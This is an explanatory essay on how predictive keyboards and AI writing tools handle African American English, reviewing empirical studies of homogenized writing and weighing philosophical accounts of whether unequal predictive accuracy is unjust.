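The closest comparison is between writers of different nationalities. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, and participants could press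 Tab to accept them.

The researchers conclude that the Americans benefited more, but their evidence for this is weak. With suggestions, the Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds (35%) and the Americans' from 232 to 161 seconds (30%). The two reductions did not differ significantly. The rise in words per second was, if anything, larger for the Indians, with an effect size of 0.48 compared with 0.33. (The measure, Cliff's delta, is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 when they don't overlap at all.)

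The conclusion rests instead on words per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted, which was lower for the Indian participants, with an effect size of 0.27. This measure uses a person's total writing speed, not the speed gained from suggestions. Suppose two people each accept four suggestions, and one goes from 0.20 to 0.30 words per second while the other stays at 0.40. The first scores 0.075 and the second 0.10, although the suggestions helped only the first. The Indian participants were slower even without suggestions, so the measure was likely to be biased against them.

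The Indians also changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, and the Americans in 59.4%. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but their test treated 100 random resamples of the same texts as new data. The resampled percentages varied by four or five points in each group, so a gap of four points could easily be chance.

Poorly matched suggestions can therefore still save a lot of time, though they may save less for AAE writers. Many of the Indian participants were probably writing in a second language, where a ready-made phrase is especially useful, while someone texting a friend in AAE already knows how to phrase the message.

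### Captions written with a suggestion bar

The evidence is best for the second step, though none of it comes from AAE writers. In 2020, Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photographs, never showed them for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when the model's confidence was fairly high. Every participant used all three versions, so the comparison doesn't depend on which people got which version.

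A word counted as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard was showing suggestions. This made it possible to compare captions written with and without them.

| | Suggestions never shown | Suggestions always shown |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable words per caption | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable words per caption | 6.7 | 5.6 |
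| Total words per caption | 14.6 | 13.9 |

The clearest effect was that captions lost about one unpredictable word each (1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). The small rise in predictable words could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is substitution, in which a writer who might have put "hitter" accepts the suggested word "man" instead. The other is skipping, in which someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" in the suggestion bar, taps it and never writes "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the bar could have encouraged at least one skip like this.

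People chose the keyboard with constant suggestions as the most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed 206 times, and the one with no suggestions 20 times. Captions written with suggestions also had fewer typing errors. Writers may well accept a slightly narrower vocabulary in exchange for these benefits, or not notice the narrowing.

The result may not apply directly to AAE, even though "be" after "she" is an unpredictable word to a model trained on SAE. Habitual "be" carries the meaning of the sentence, whereas a colour adjective in a caption is optional. Prediction was also unusually easy in the study, because the keyboard's model had learned from other photo captions, and its first guess was right 46% of the time. Arnold and colleagues warn against assuming that commercial keyboards have an effect of the same size.

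### Indian essays that became more American

The experiment with Indian and American writers tested whether suggestions make the two groups write more alike. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how similar the lists were. They also trained a simple classifier to guess from these numbers whether the writer was Indian or American.

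| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Classifier accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% | 0.71 |
| Classifier accuracy, email only | 82.9% | 60.0% | 3.56 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. The first effect is small to moderate. The other two can't be compared with it, because their spread is measured between repeated runs of the classifier, not between pairs of texts.

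The classifier was right about only 60% of the emails written with suggestions. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, because 55% of the people who received suggestions were Indian. A request for leave doesn't mention topics such as biryani or Diwali that could identify the writer as Indian, so the suggestions must have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Grammatical errors did not fall significantly in the Indian texts, so it is unlikely that the suggestions were merely correcting mistakes.

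The two groups' writing could become more similar because either group changed, so the researchers also compared each group's texts written with suggestions to the other group's unaided texts. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing (d = 0.22). They also brought American writing closer to unaided Indian writing, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.12). Both groups' writing seems to have moved towards GPT-4o's style, which is closer to the American one. The significance tests for these comparisons overstate the evidence, because they count every pair of texts as a separate observation even though each text appears in dozens of pairs.

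Some changes are easy to see in the texts. One description of Diwali written without suggestions mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with suggestions mentions family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant writing without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, but three writing with suggestions did, though three essays are too few to prove much.

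### "People can just ignore them"

Writers can reject most suggestions and still take about half their text from them, which weakens the common reply that nobody has to accept a suggestion. Participants in this experiment accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, and 69% of the rejected ones disappeared within half a second as the person typed on. Yet suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the average Indian text and 42% in the average American one, because each could be ten words long.

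A phone's suggestion bar usually adds one word at a time, so it should have less influence than longer suggestions do. In another of Arnold's experiments, 20 students reviewed restaurants on a keyboard that sometimes previewed whole phrases, and the phrases affected the content more than single words did. Writers also tend to ignore poor suggestions, which could protect AAE where the SAE alternative is plainly wrong. This is less likely to help where the alternative is close enough, as when the phone offers "is" to someone who would have written "she tall".

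The reply doesn't work for autocorrect, which changes the word unless the writer notices and changes it back. It also doesn't fully answer worries about tools that rewrite a finished text, because the writer has to compare two versions to see what was removed. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) found that language models removed 71.5% of pragmatic markers (expressions that do social work such as showing politeness) from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Asking the models to preserve them reduced the loss by 29%. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models revising personal narratives turned contractions into full forms and informal phrases into standard prose. Instructions to keep the author's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. These results describe what models do to a text, and a writer who sees such a revision may reject it. The first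 study had no human participants.

No published experiment appears to have compared what AAE writers produce with and without suggestions. Interview participants said they went on using AAE, but interviews can't replace such an experiment. Arnold points out that writers may not notice how suggestions affect them, and someone who now writes "she is tall" a little more often would probably not remember it. A researcher could test the effect fairly simply by having AAE writers message their friends on a keyboard that shows suggestions on randomly chosen days, then counting features such as habitual "be" and omitted "is".

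Studying messages to friends would be important, because many AAE speakers choose SAE for other audiences. If a woman accepts the standard word in an email to her manager, the software may simply be helping her write as she had already decided to. Blodgett's doctoral dissertation, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (2021), relays an objection to treating this choice as an ordinary matter of style. Schools often teach that AAE suits some settings and standard English others, and critics say that this advice makes Black students and teachers insecure about their own language. So other people's prejudice is part of the reason for the choice. But a writer who faces that prejudice still has to send the email, and would hardly be better off if the software stopped helping.

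### Is less AAE published?

There is no direct evidence for the third step. Several studies have examined whether published writing has become less varied in general since chatbots became popular, and their results conflict.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts on several online platforms became more alike in linguistic complexity when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use of language models predicted further narrowing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts from the chatbot era carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. Having a language model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces much more. The paper treats that result as an upper limit, because not all authors have a model rewrite their whole abstract.

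*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), however, found little sign of convergence in 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. By one measure, vocabulary became 18.9% more varied, and the mix of long and short sentences hardly changed. The one exception was that papers shared about a tenth more four-word phrases in 2021–2025 than in the previous decade. The paper's explanation is that authors adopt the tools unevenly and edit what they get, so published prose needn't be as uniform as a model's raw output.

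None of these studies counted AAE forms. Research papers are a poor place to look for them, because researchers were already expected to write in a standard variety, and a paper can use a wider vocabulary without containing any dialect forms. A better test would follow the same people's public posts over several years, though it would still be hard to separate the effect of keyboard suggestions from changes in slang, audience or the platform.

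Content moderation could also make AAE disappear from public view. In their 2020 survey of research on bias in language technology, Blodgett and colleagues explain that if toxicity detectors score AAE posts as offensive, platforms may remove more of them, and speakers may change how they write to avoid removal. Better auto-complete suggestions would not relieve this pressure, because moderation happens after the text is written.

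### How a "correct" variety sustains social rank

The fourth step draws on an older argument in sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently more correct or valuable than the others. Linguists reject this belief because every variety can express whatever its speakers need to say, but the belief has effects even if it is false.

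Roughly, the argument is that the variety spoken by people with power becomes the one that schools teach and employers expect. Other varieties then look like failed attempts at it, and their speakers look careless or unintelligent. Teachers, landlords and jurors act on that impression. The results seem to confirm it, since speakers of the standard variety do get better grades and jobs. The inequality then looks like a consequence of how people talk, and the obvious remedy seems to be for speakers of other varieties to talk differently.

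Blodgett describes research in which listeners could tell from a single word whether a speaker was using AAE, Chicano English or standard English, which is enough for a landlord to discriminate over the phone. Blodgett and colleagues cite studies in which AAE speakers faced penalties in education, in the search for housing and in court, where people misunderstood or disbelieved their testimony. Some Black speakers face prejudice even when they use standard English, so changing how they talk is at best a partial remedy.

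The survey also examines how technology and such beliefs reinforce each other. If software handles SAE well and underlines AAE, "good" language may come to mean language that the software can handle. The beliefs can also influence what companies build. The survey repeats a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* about an Apple employee working on speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When the employee asked about African-American English, the boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market." This is one person's account, but it illustrates well how discrimination leaves a group with less money, which then becomes a reason not to serve it.

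Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, extend the argument to chatbots. They cite a test in which replies to AAE prompts contained over 96% fewer features of the dialect than the prompts did. They argue that if people read a lot of such text, SAE will seem the natural default. This is plausible, but their paper is a review and a classification of harms, and they did not measure whether reading AI-written text changes anyone's opinion of AAE. No study cited here has measured this for keyboard suggestions either. The nearest evidence is the interviewees' accounts of self-doubt, but they had met the same attitudes at school and at work long before they had smartphones.

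Exposure may not raise a word's prestige, although the argument requires it to. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) examines the dispute over "delve", a word ChatGPT uses a lot. In a large collection of news texts, "delve into" held steady at about 1.5 to 1.7 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023. The word did not gain prestige from this. The American investor Paul Graham wrote in a post with over 17 million views that it was a sign of text by ChatGPT, and Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school.

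The episode suggests that readers can come to distrust wording because software overuses it. If polished standard prose comes to look machine-made, a message in AAE might start to look more human. But the Nigerians in the dispute were using the kind of formal English that schools reward, and readers still doubted them. Ugwuanyi says AI may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms, but may also expose people to more of its varieties.

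A shared standard helps strangers understand one another, which is a good argument for having one. The lawyer who misunderstood "she be drunk" would not have made that mistake if the client had used SAE. But under the present arrangement, the client suffers when the lawyer has never learned AAE grammar. People can use a standard with strangers without believing that every other variety is wrong. The benefit also disappears when both people use AAE, as friends texting each other often do, and a phone that pushes them towards SAE then hinders understanding.

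### What later models learn

The mechanism in the fifth step is sound. An accepted suggestion looks the same in the final message as a word typed by hand, so keyboard makers train on both. Text collected from the web likewise includes what people publish with the help of writing tools. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites studies in which making a model choose words more randomly did not restore the variety it had lost by training on machine-written text. Those studies cover a more extreme case than keyboard training, though, because most messages are still largely people's own words.

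The size of the effect depends on how often writers accept a suggested word they didn't want. In the invented "is/be" example, AAE makes up 10% of the text. If AAE writers accept "is" in one out of ten cases where they wanted "be", they use "be" 54% of the time instead of 60% in the next model's training text, and that model's probability for "be" falls from 0.105 to 0.099. For someone who wants "be", the loss rises from 2.25 to 2.31 nats. Hardly anyone would notice, unless "be" had barely made the last place in the suggestion bar and now dropped out of it.

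The decline does not have to continue either. If writers keep accepting the suggestion in one case out of ten, the next round of training text will again have "be" 54% of the time, and the model will stay at that rate. For the gap to keep growing, the slightly worse predictions would have to make people accept suggestions more often, or years of seeing "is" would have to change what they want to write. Some of Basoah's participants fear the second, particularly for children who grow up with these tools and may take them as a guide to how they should speak.

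## Is unequal predictive accuracy unjust?

Unequal accuracy is not always unjust, because some people's next words may be harder to guess. The case for calling it unjust is strongest when a keyboard maker could make suggestions much better for AAE writers, without much burden on anyone else, and doesn't. Even then, philosophers disagree about what makes the inequality wrong, and some think it is wrong only if its effects are bad enough.

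### Accuracy as something to share out

Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource that a developer allocates among groups of users. On this view, average-loss training already allocates accuracy, giving priority to the groups that supply the most text. They present worst-case training as an application of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

Rawls's difference principle requires that inequalities in such things as income and wealth be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (*A Response*, *Virginia Law Review*, 2024). Surgeons may earn more than cleaners, for example, if the higher pay leaves cleaners better off than any other arrangement would. Hashimoto and colleagues apply the principle to auto-complete by looking for the model that is best for the worst-served group. They also adopt Rawls's claim that such an arrangement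 lasts because even the people who do worst under it can accept it.

Accuracy can improve for one group without getting worse for another, unlike shares of a fixed sum of money. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), which is about EU discrimination law, points out that giving a minority's examples extra weight in training may produce a model that is better for the minority and no worse for everyone else.

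The worst-off may also be different people in the two cases. Rawls meant people with the least income, wealth and opportunity, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues protect whichever group has the highest loss. A rich lawyer who often uses Latin in messages may get very poor suggestions, and worst-case training would protect the lawyer too. But comparing average accuracy does fit Rawls's view in one respect. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, not to the single worst-off person.

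### Three models

Suppose a developer can choose among three models, and 90% of the words that people type are in SAE and 10% in AAE. The invented figures below show how often each model's top three suggestions include the word the user wants.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Average | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 40% | 58% | Someone who wants the highest average |
| Compromise | 58% | 48% | 57% | Someone who follows the difference principle |
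| Equal | 47% | 47% | 47% | Someone who wants strict equality |

The problem with the Equal model is that it closes the gap by making suggestions worse for everybody. It is 11 points worse than the Compromise model for SAE writers and one point worse for AAE writers. A keyboard that never suggested the right word would also close the gap. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses it as a problem for methods that aim only at equal performance. Most people who care about equality can avoid the objection by treating equality as one good among several and saying that the Equal model is better in one respect but worse overall.

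Equality can still be a useful starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured the gains from cooperation against an equal division, not against what people already have. Compared with 47% for everyone, the Compromise model improves suggestions for both groups, while the Majority model adds 13 points for SAE writers and takes seven from AAE writers. Rawls would compare the AAE writers' 40% with that equal share, whereas a defender of the Majority model could compare it with no suggestions at all and argue that AAE writers are still better off.

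The hard choice is between the Majority and Compromise models. Over 1,000 words, the Compromise model gives 18 fewer correct suggestions on the 900 SAE words and eight more on the 100 AAE words. If AAE made up more than 20% of the words, the Compromise model would have the higher average accuracy. Anyone who chooses by average accuracy must therefore say that AAE writers should get the eight-point improvement only if there are enough of them, although it is worth the same to each of them however many there are.

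### Does the difference principle apply to a keyboard?

Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, whose parts a Prindle Institute essay (2026) lists as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised property, the economy and the family. A phone keyboard does not obviously belong on that list. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that principles designed for a society's institutions don't determine what individuals ought to do, so researchers who borrow them have not yet explained why a developer must follow them.

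*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that the principles should apply on a smaller scale too, because companies are part of society and their actions affect how it is organised. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues instead that the basic structure consists partly of technical systems, that AI increasingly shapes these systems, and that egalitarian principles apply to AI where it does so. This argument applies much better to software that helps a court set bail than to a keyboard. People use keyboards to apply for jobs and write to officials, but poor suggestions don't stop anyone from doing either.

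Even if the difference principle applies, following it in every product may not produce a fair result overall. *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (Franke, 2024) raises this problem. Suppose a keyboard can give groups X and Y four units of benefit each, or give X ten and Y three. A voice assistant can also give them four each, or give X three and Y ten. Applying the difference principle to each product separately would mean choosing four each both times, for a total of eight per group. The unequal versions would have given each group 13. *Fairness and Aggregation* (Paseau and Saunders, 2015) makes the general point that two unfair distributions can add up to a fair one, and two fair ones can add up to an unfair one.

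AAE speakers' losses seem unlikely to cancel out in this way, because language identifiers, speech recognisers and toxicity classifiers have also tended to serve them worse. Franke's point gives little reason to leave the keyboard as it is, though it is a good reason not to claim that a fair keyboard makes society fair.

### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, avoid the question of the basic structure by proposing a principle for predictive models themselves. Under this principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for systematically advantaged ones.

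The Majority model fails this test, since switching to the Compromise model would raise accuracy by eight points for AAE writers and lower it by two for SAE writers, a loss that hardly looks disproportionate. The Equal model also fails, because switching to the Compromise model would help both groups. The Compromise model passes unless a better model is possible. It would fail if, for example, a developer could build a model with 57% accuracy for SAE and 54% for AAE. The test is only a minimum requirement, so a model that passes it could still be unjust for some other reason.

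Lazar and Stone's principle and the difference principle diverge when a small improvement for the worst-served group requires a large loss for others. Suppose a model would raise AAE accuracy from 48% to 48.5% but cut SAE accuracy from 58% to 49%. The difference principle favours this model because the worst-served group does slightly better. Lazar and Stone's principle does not require it, because a nine-point loss is disproportionate to a half-point gain. But their principle does not specify how large a loss is disproportionate, so people could reasonably disagree about less extreme cases. Someone who counted suggestions instead of percentage points might even think the Compromise model sacrifices too much, with 18 suggestions lost for eight gained.

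Lazar and Stone hold that such a gap can deserve moral criticism however people use the predictions. They argue that unjust societies produce tools that work better for advantaged groups, and that these tools help sustain the injustice. People collect data about advantaged groups, treat their lives as normal and end up understanding everyone else less well. Developers can help make up for this pattern by giving disadvantaged groups priority, but they take part in it if they accept the gap.

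This sounds rather like an argument about consequences after all, although Lazar and Stone don't need to show that a particular model harmed a particular writer. They do need the broader claim that such tools help to sustain injustice, which they acknowledge is empirical.

They also have practical reasons for judging predictions separately from the decisions based on them. A bank may cite a prediction to justify refusing a loan, but this would be circular if the prediction counted as good only because of the decisions it led to. Developers who adjust predictions to bring about the society they want may bypass democratic decisions. For example, a keyboard maker who wanted AAE to spread could suggest it to everybody, but most of those suggestions would be wrong. Predictive justice requires only better guesses at what each person was going to write.

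Lazar and Stone argue that two gaps of the same size can be unjust to different degrees. In their view, underperformance counts fully only if it is avoidable, so any part of the AAE gap that would remain with the best possible model matters less. The cause of a gap also matters, as in their example of exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

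Some causes of AAE's scarcity in training text are more objectionable than others. Schools discourage people from writing it, and crude filters remove some of what they do write. But even in a society that had always respected AAE, its writers would probably be a minority, and average-loss training would still give them less weight. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) uses a similar thought experiment to assess crime data, asking whether the data would still help to predict crime in a world without the injustices that shaped them. The test is mainly for punitive uses such as policing, but the thought experiment also helps to separate the part of the AAE accuracy gap caused by injustice from the part caused by AAE writers being a minority.

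Finally, Lazar and Stone think going along with injustice is worse when a powerful organisation does it. The same accuracy gap would therefore be more serious in a keyboard that Google or Apple supplies to millions of people than in a hobbyist's app.

### The case for the highest average

The economist John Harsanyi defended average welfare with a thought experiment that Rawls also used, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, while Harsanyi thought they would treat every position as equally likely and choose the rules with the highest expected welfare, which is the average across all positions. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) notes that the dispute depends partly on whether the people choosing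 avoid risk and whether they should assume equal chances.

Someone with a 90% chance of being an SAE writer and a 10% chance of being an AAE writer would expect 58% accuracy from the Majority model and 57% from the Compromise model. Harsanyi's argument arguably suits a keyboard better than a constitution. Extreme caution makes most sense when nobody knows the odds and a bad result could ruin a life. Developers can estimate how many people write AAE, and the worst result here is poor suggestions. Harsanyi also objected that looking only at the worst-off leads to absurd choices, and choosing the Costly model would be a small example.

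Philosophers still disagree about what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that they would reject Rawls's difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson assumes a group should choose as a rational individual would, an assumption that already favours utilitarianism.

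But Harsanyi averages welfare, not accuracy. The Compromise model would have the higher average welfare if a correct suggestion were worth more than 2.25 times as much to an AAE writer as to an SAE writer. AAE writers get fewer correct suggestions, but that alone probably doesn't make each one worth that much more. If equal percentage increases in accuracy were equally valuable, so that going from 40% to 44% was worth as much as going from 60% to 66%, the Majority model would still have slightly higher average welfare. A correct suggestion could be worth more to AAE writers for other reasons, such as preventing an unwanted autocorrection, but nobody seems to have measured this.

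A stronger reply to Harsanyi is that the same people keep losing. If every developer of language software maximises average accuracy, AAE speakers may get the lowest accuracy in product after product. Harsanyi could accept this point, because losses concentrated on one group may reduce welfare more than the same losses spread over many groups. But a developer then can't show that the Majority model is best by looking at one keyboard alone.

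### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In Hedden's example, everyone has a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins.

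A program reads each label and predicts heads if the figure is above 50%. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, the program is wrong about four of the 20 people in room A (three with 75% coins and one with a 12.5% coin) and eight of the 20 in room B. The error rate is twice as high in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. Half the people in each room get heads, the program ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better.

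This example convincingly answers the view that every gap is unfair. If AAE writers' next words were more evenly divided among several possibilities, even the best model would be wrong more often for them. But the example doesn't justify a keyboard that has learned SAE well and AAE badly, because Hedden's program makes the best possible predictions for both rooms.

Such a keyboard may even fail the one statistical test that Hedden thinks might be necessary for fairness. The test, calibration within groups, requires that events a model gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time in each group. In the "is/be" example, the shared model gave "is" a probability of 89.5%, but SAE writers used it 95% of the time and AAE writers only 40%. If the words typed so far don't reveal the dialect, the model can pass the test only with other information about the writer. Hedden considers a similar case,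 in which the room is the only clue to a person's coin, and is inclined to let the program use that clue.

Hedden admits that the rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and no influence on people's coins. Lazar and Stone accept that the example contains no injustice, but think the gap would start to look unfair if people played repeatedly for real benefits in an unjust society. Hedden had already argued in 2021 that payoffs alone would not make it unfair. A paper summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every system, but argues that they might be in some of the most widely used ones.

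### Do only the consequences count?

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction model cannot be unfair in itself, and that only its use can create unfairness. If the Majority model sat on a researcher's computer and nobody typed with it, its 20-point gap would affect no one, and it is hard to see who could complain. If the same model is unfair in a keyboard, its use must make it unfair.

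For keyboards, this view and Lazar and Stone's will usually lead to the same verdict, because each suggestion reaches the writer immediately. The two views diverge when evidence about consequences is missing. Researchers have not tested most of the steps by which poor suggestions might push AAE out of public writing, so someone who counts only consequences has to rely mainly on the extra typing and annoyance. Lazar and Stone's argument instead requires an avoidable gap in accuracy and a broader pattern of injustice, but nobody has published a measurement of that gap for a commercial keyboard either.

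Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, object to judging a model by its performance on a fixed set of data, because people and institutions change in response to the model. Suppose the Majority model's AAE users get tired of correcting their phones and start writing half their words in SAE. Its accuracy for these users rises from 40% to 50%, so the gap between the two groups of people halves. A developer who tracked only the gap would record this as progress, even though the model is no better and the users have given up some of their use of AAE.

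### A few key presses

The stakes may be too small for this to count as an injustice. Someone who types 300 words of AAE a day with the Majority model gets 60 fewer correct suggestions than an SAE writer. If each suggestion would have saved two key presses, and the person makes three presses a second, the loss is 40 seconds a day. This is probably an overestimate, because reading suggestions also takes time.

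Adding up the time writers lose supports the Majority model. If a million people each lose 40 seconds a day, they lose about 11,000 hours between them. But the total must include SAE writers' losses as well as AAE writers' losses, and the Compromise model takes more suggestions from SAE writers in total than it adds for AAE writers.

Comparing what each person stands to lose is more convincing. If losing eight points of accuracy is trivial to an AAE writer, losing two is even more trivial to an SAE writer, so small stakes don't justify preferring the Majority model. They are still a reason to limit how much a company must spend on the problem, and to worry more about biased bail decisions.

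Small failures also matter more when people can't escape them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Creel and Hellman's argument that an arbitrary error by one lender's software is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every lender makes the same error and the person can't borrow at all. If all the main keyboards were trained on similar text, an AAE writer gains little by switching. But poor suggestions don't exclude that writer from anything as important as credit.

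### Worse service and being marked wrong

Counting key presses can show that an AAE writer gets fewer useful suggestions, and so worse service, than an SAE writer. It doesn't measure the harm done when the phone treats a correct word as a mistake, by underlining "finna" in red or changing it to "gonna". A paper summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an account of fairness that covers both harms, because it includes respect between people as well as the distribution of benefits.

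The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one ought to be. The complaint about worse service is of the first kind, because it depends on a comparison with SAE writers. Someone whose phone marks a correct word as an error has a complaint of the second kind, which holds however the phone treats anyone else. Marking correct SAE words as errors too would not resolve it.

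Equal accuracy would therefore not be enough. Even if the wanted word were among the top three suggestions 58% of the time in both dialects, a separate spelling checker could still underline every "finna", which top-three accuracy does not measure. Better prediction would help somewhat, because autocorrect would replace fewer AAE words.

A keyboard maker can also stop marking AAE words as errors long before its predictions are equally good for both dialects. Adding "finna" to the dictionary would barely affect SAE writers, though the phone would occasionally fail to correct a mistyped "gonna", so followers of Harsanyi and Rawls could agree on it. Grammar checkers are harder to get right because some AAE speakers want help turning their sentences into SAE for a job application. A checker could offer them the SAE version without labelling the original an error.

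## How can a system predict several dialects well?

To predict several dialects well, a system must have learned each of them and have some evidence of which one the writer is using. Developers can tune predictions to a person, add AAE text to the training data or adjust a finished model. All three have improved predictions in tests, usually with little loss of accuracy for other writers. But adjusting finished models, the approach tested in most detail on AAE, left most of the accuracy gap. Even with better predictions, developers would still have to decide when to offer AAE, because many Black Americans want it in some kinds of writing and not in others.

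### Learning from a writer and the writer's friends

Tuning a model to one person doesn't change anyone else's suggestions, so it doesn't make them less accurate for SAE writers. Soothsayer, the system described in *Using idiolects and sociolects to improve word prediction* (Stoop and van den Bosch, 2014), went beyond a personal dictionary by learning from a person's own tweets and those of their friends.

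The test of Soothsayer, a word-prediction system, used tweets from 100 very active Dutch Twitter users, each with 61,000 to 168,000 words of tweets. Soothsayer learned from the older 90% of a person's tweets, and a simulated typist then entered the rest, accepting each correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. To make a suggestion, Soothsayer searched for the preceding words in the person's own tweets, then in 55 million words of blogs, emails and Wikipedia articles. If it found nothing suitable, it tried the last 300 words typed, and finally lists of common words. Two people counted as friends if each had mentioned the other at least three times.

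| Text that Soothsayer learned from | Keystrokes saved |
|---|---|
| General text | 23.2% |
| The person's own tweets | 26.7% |
| Own tweets and general text | 29.7% |
| The same, plus strangers' tweets | 31.2% |
| The same, plus friends' tweets instead of strangers' | 33.9% |

Friends' tweets saved 2.7 percentage points more than a similar amount of strangers' tweets. This difference is the best measure here of what a shared way of writing adds. The benefit of a person's own tweets is harder to interpret because the general text contained no tweets, so some of the improvement may come from learning how people write on Twitter rather than how that person writes.

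The memory of the last 300 words was surprisingly useful. Without it, general text alone saved only 14.4% of keystrokes. Such a memory could help an AAE writer on a new phone immediately, since it could offer "finna" after a single use. But it only completes words that the person has started typing and does not use the words before them, so it could not suggest "be" after "she".

Friends' messages could help more with grammar. Someone who uses habitual "be" nine times a month gives a phone few examples to learn from, but ten friends who use it as often would bring the total to about 100. Twitter posts are public, but a keyboard would need access to private messages that the friends may not want to share.

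Savings also varied a lot between people, from 21.3% to 56.2% with friends' tweets included. Including those tweets lowered one person's savings from 27.2% to 24.6%. The test is old and did not involve AAE. A modern neural model predicts better to begin with, so personal text may add less to it.

### More AAE text, and who controls it

Adding training text in a dialect that has little of it should help that dialect's writers much more than it hurts others. Stoop and van den Bosch cite an earlier experiment in which each tenfold increase in training text raised the share of keystrokes saved by about six percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 words raised it from 15% to 21%, and going from one million to ten million raised it from 40% to 46%.

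Suppose AAE's share of a fixed amount of training text rises from 0.2% to 2%. If the two dialects had nothing in common, this rule would predict a gain of six points for AAE writers and a loss of about 0.05 points for SAE writers. The real gain would be smaller, because a model already learns much of AAE from SAE text, and the loss could be larger where the dialects continue the same words differently, as with "is" and "be".

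*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests the effect of extra AAE text more directly. The researchers fine-tuned six finished models, training them further on 7,000 pairs of tweets and SAE translations, with each text ending in the same dialect as its opening. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Perplexity on AAE fell by 2.0% to 8.8%, while perplexity on SAE rose by less than 3% in five models and by 12% in the sixth, Phi-3. The improvement on AAE is useful for so little text, but small compared with the gap between the dialects, since perplexity was two to five times as high on AAE as on SAE.

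Project Elevate Black Voices, the largest recent effort to collect AAE data with a Black institution, focused on speech. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and Google collected 600 hours of recordings from speakers in 32 states. They held events in several cities where local Black panellists discussed technology and AI, then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), quotes from interviews with Lucretia Williams, the project's leader at Howard, sometimes appear with an "-ed" missing, which she attributes to transcription software.

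Howard University owns the recordings and decides who may license them, while Google may use them to improve its products. Howard decided to give researchers at historically Black colleges and universities access first and to consider other organisations later.

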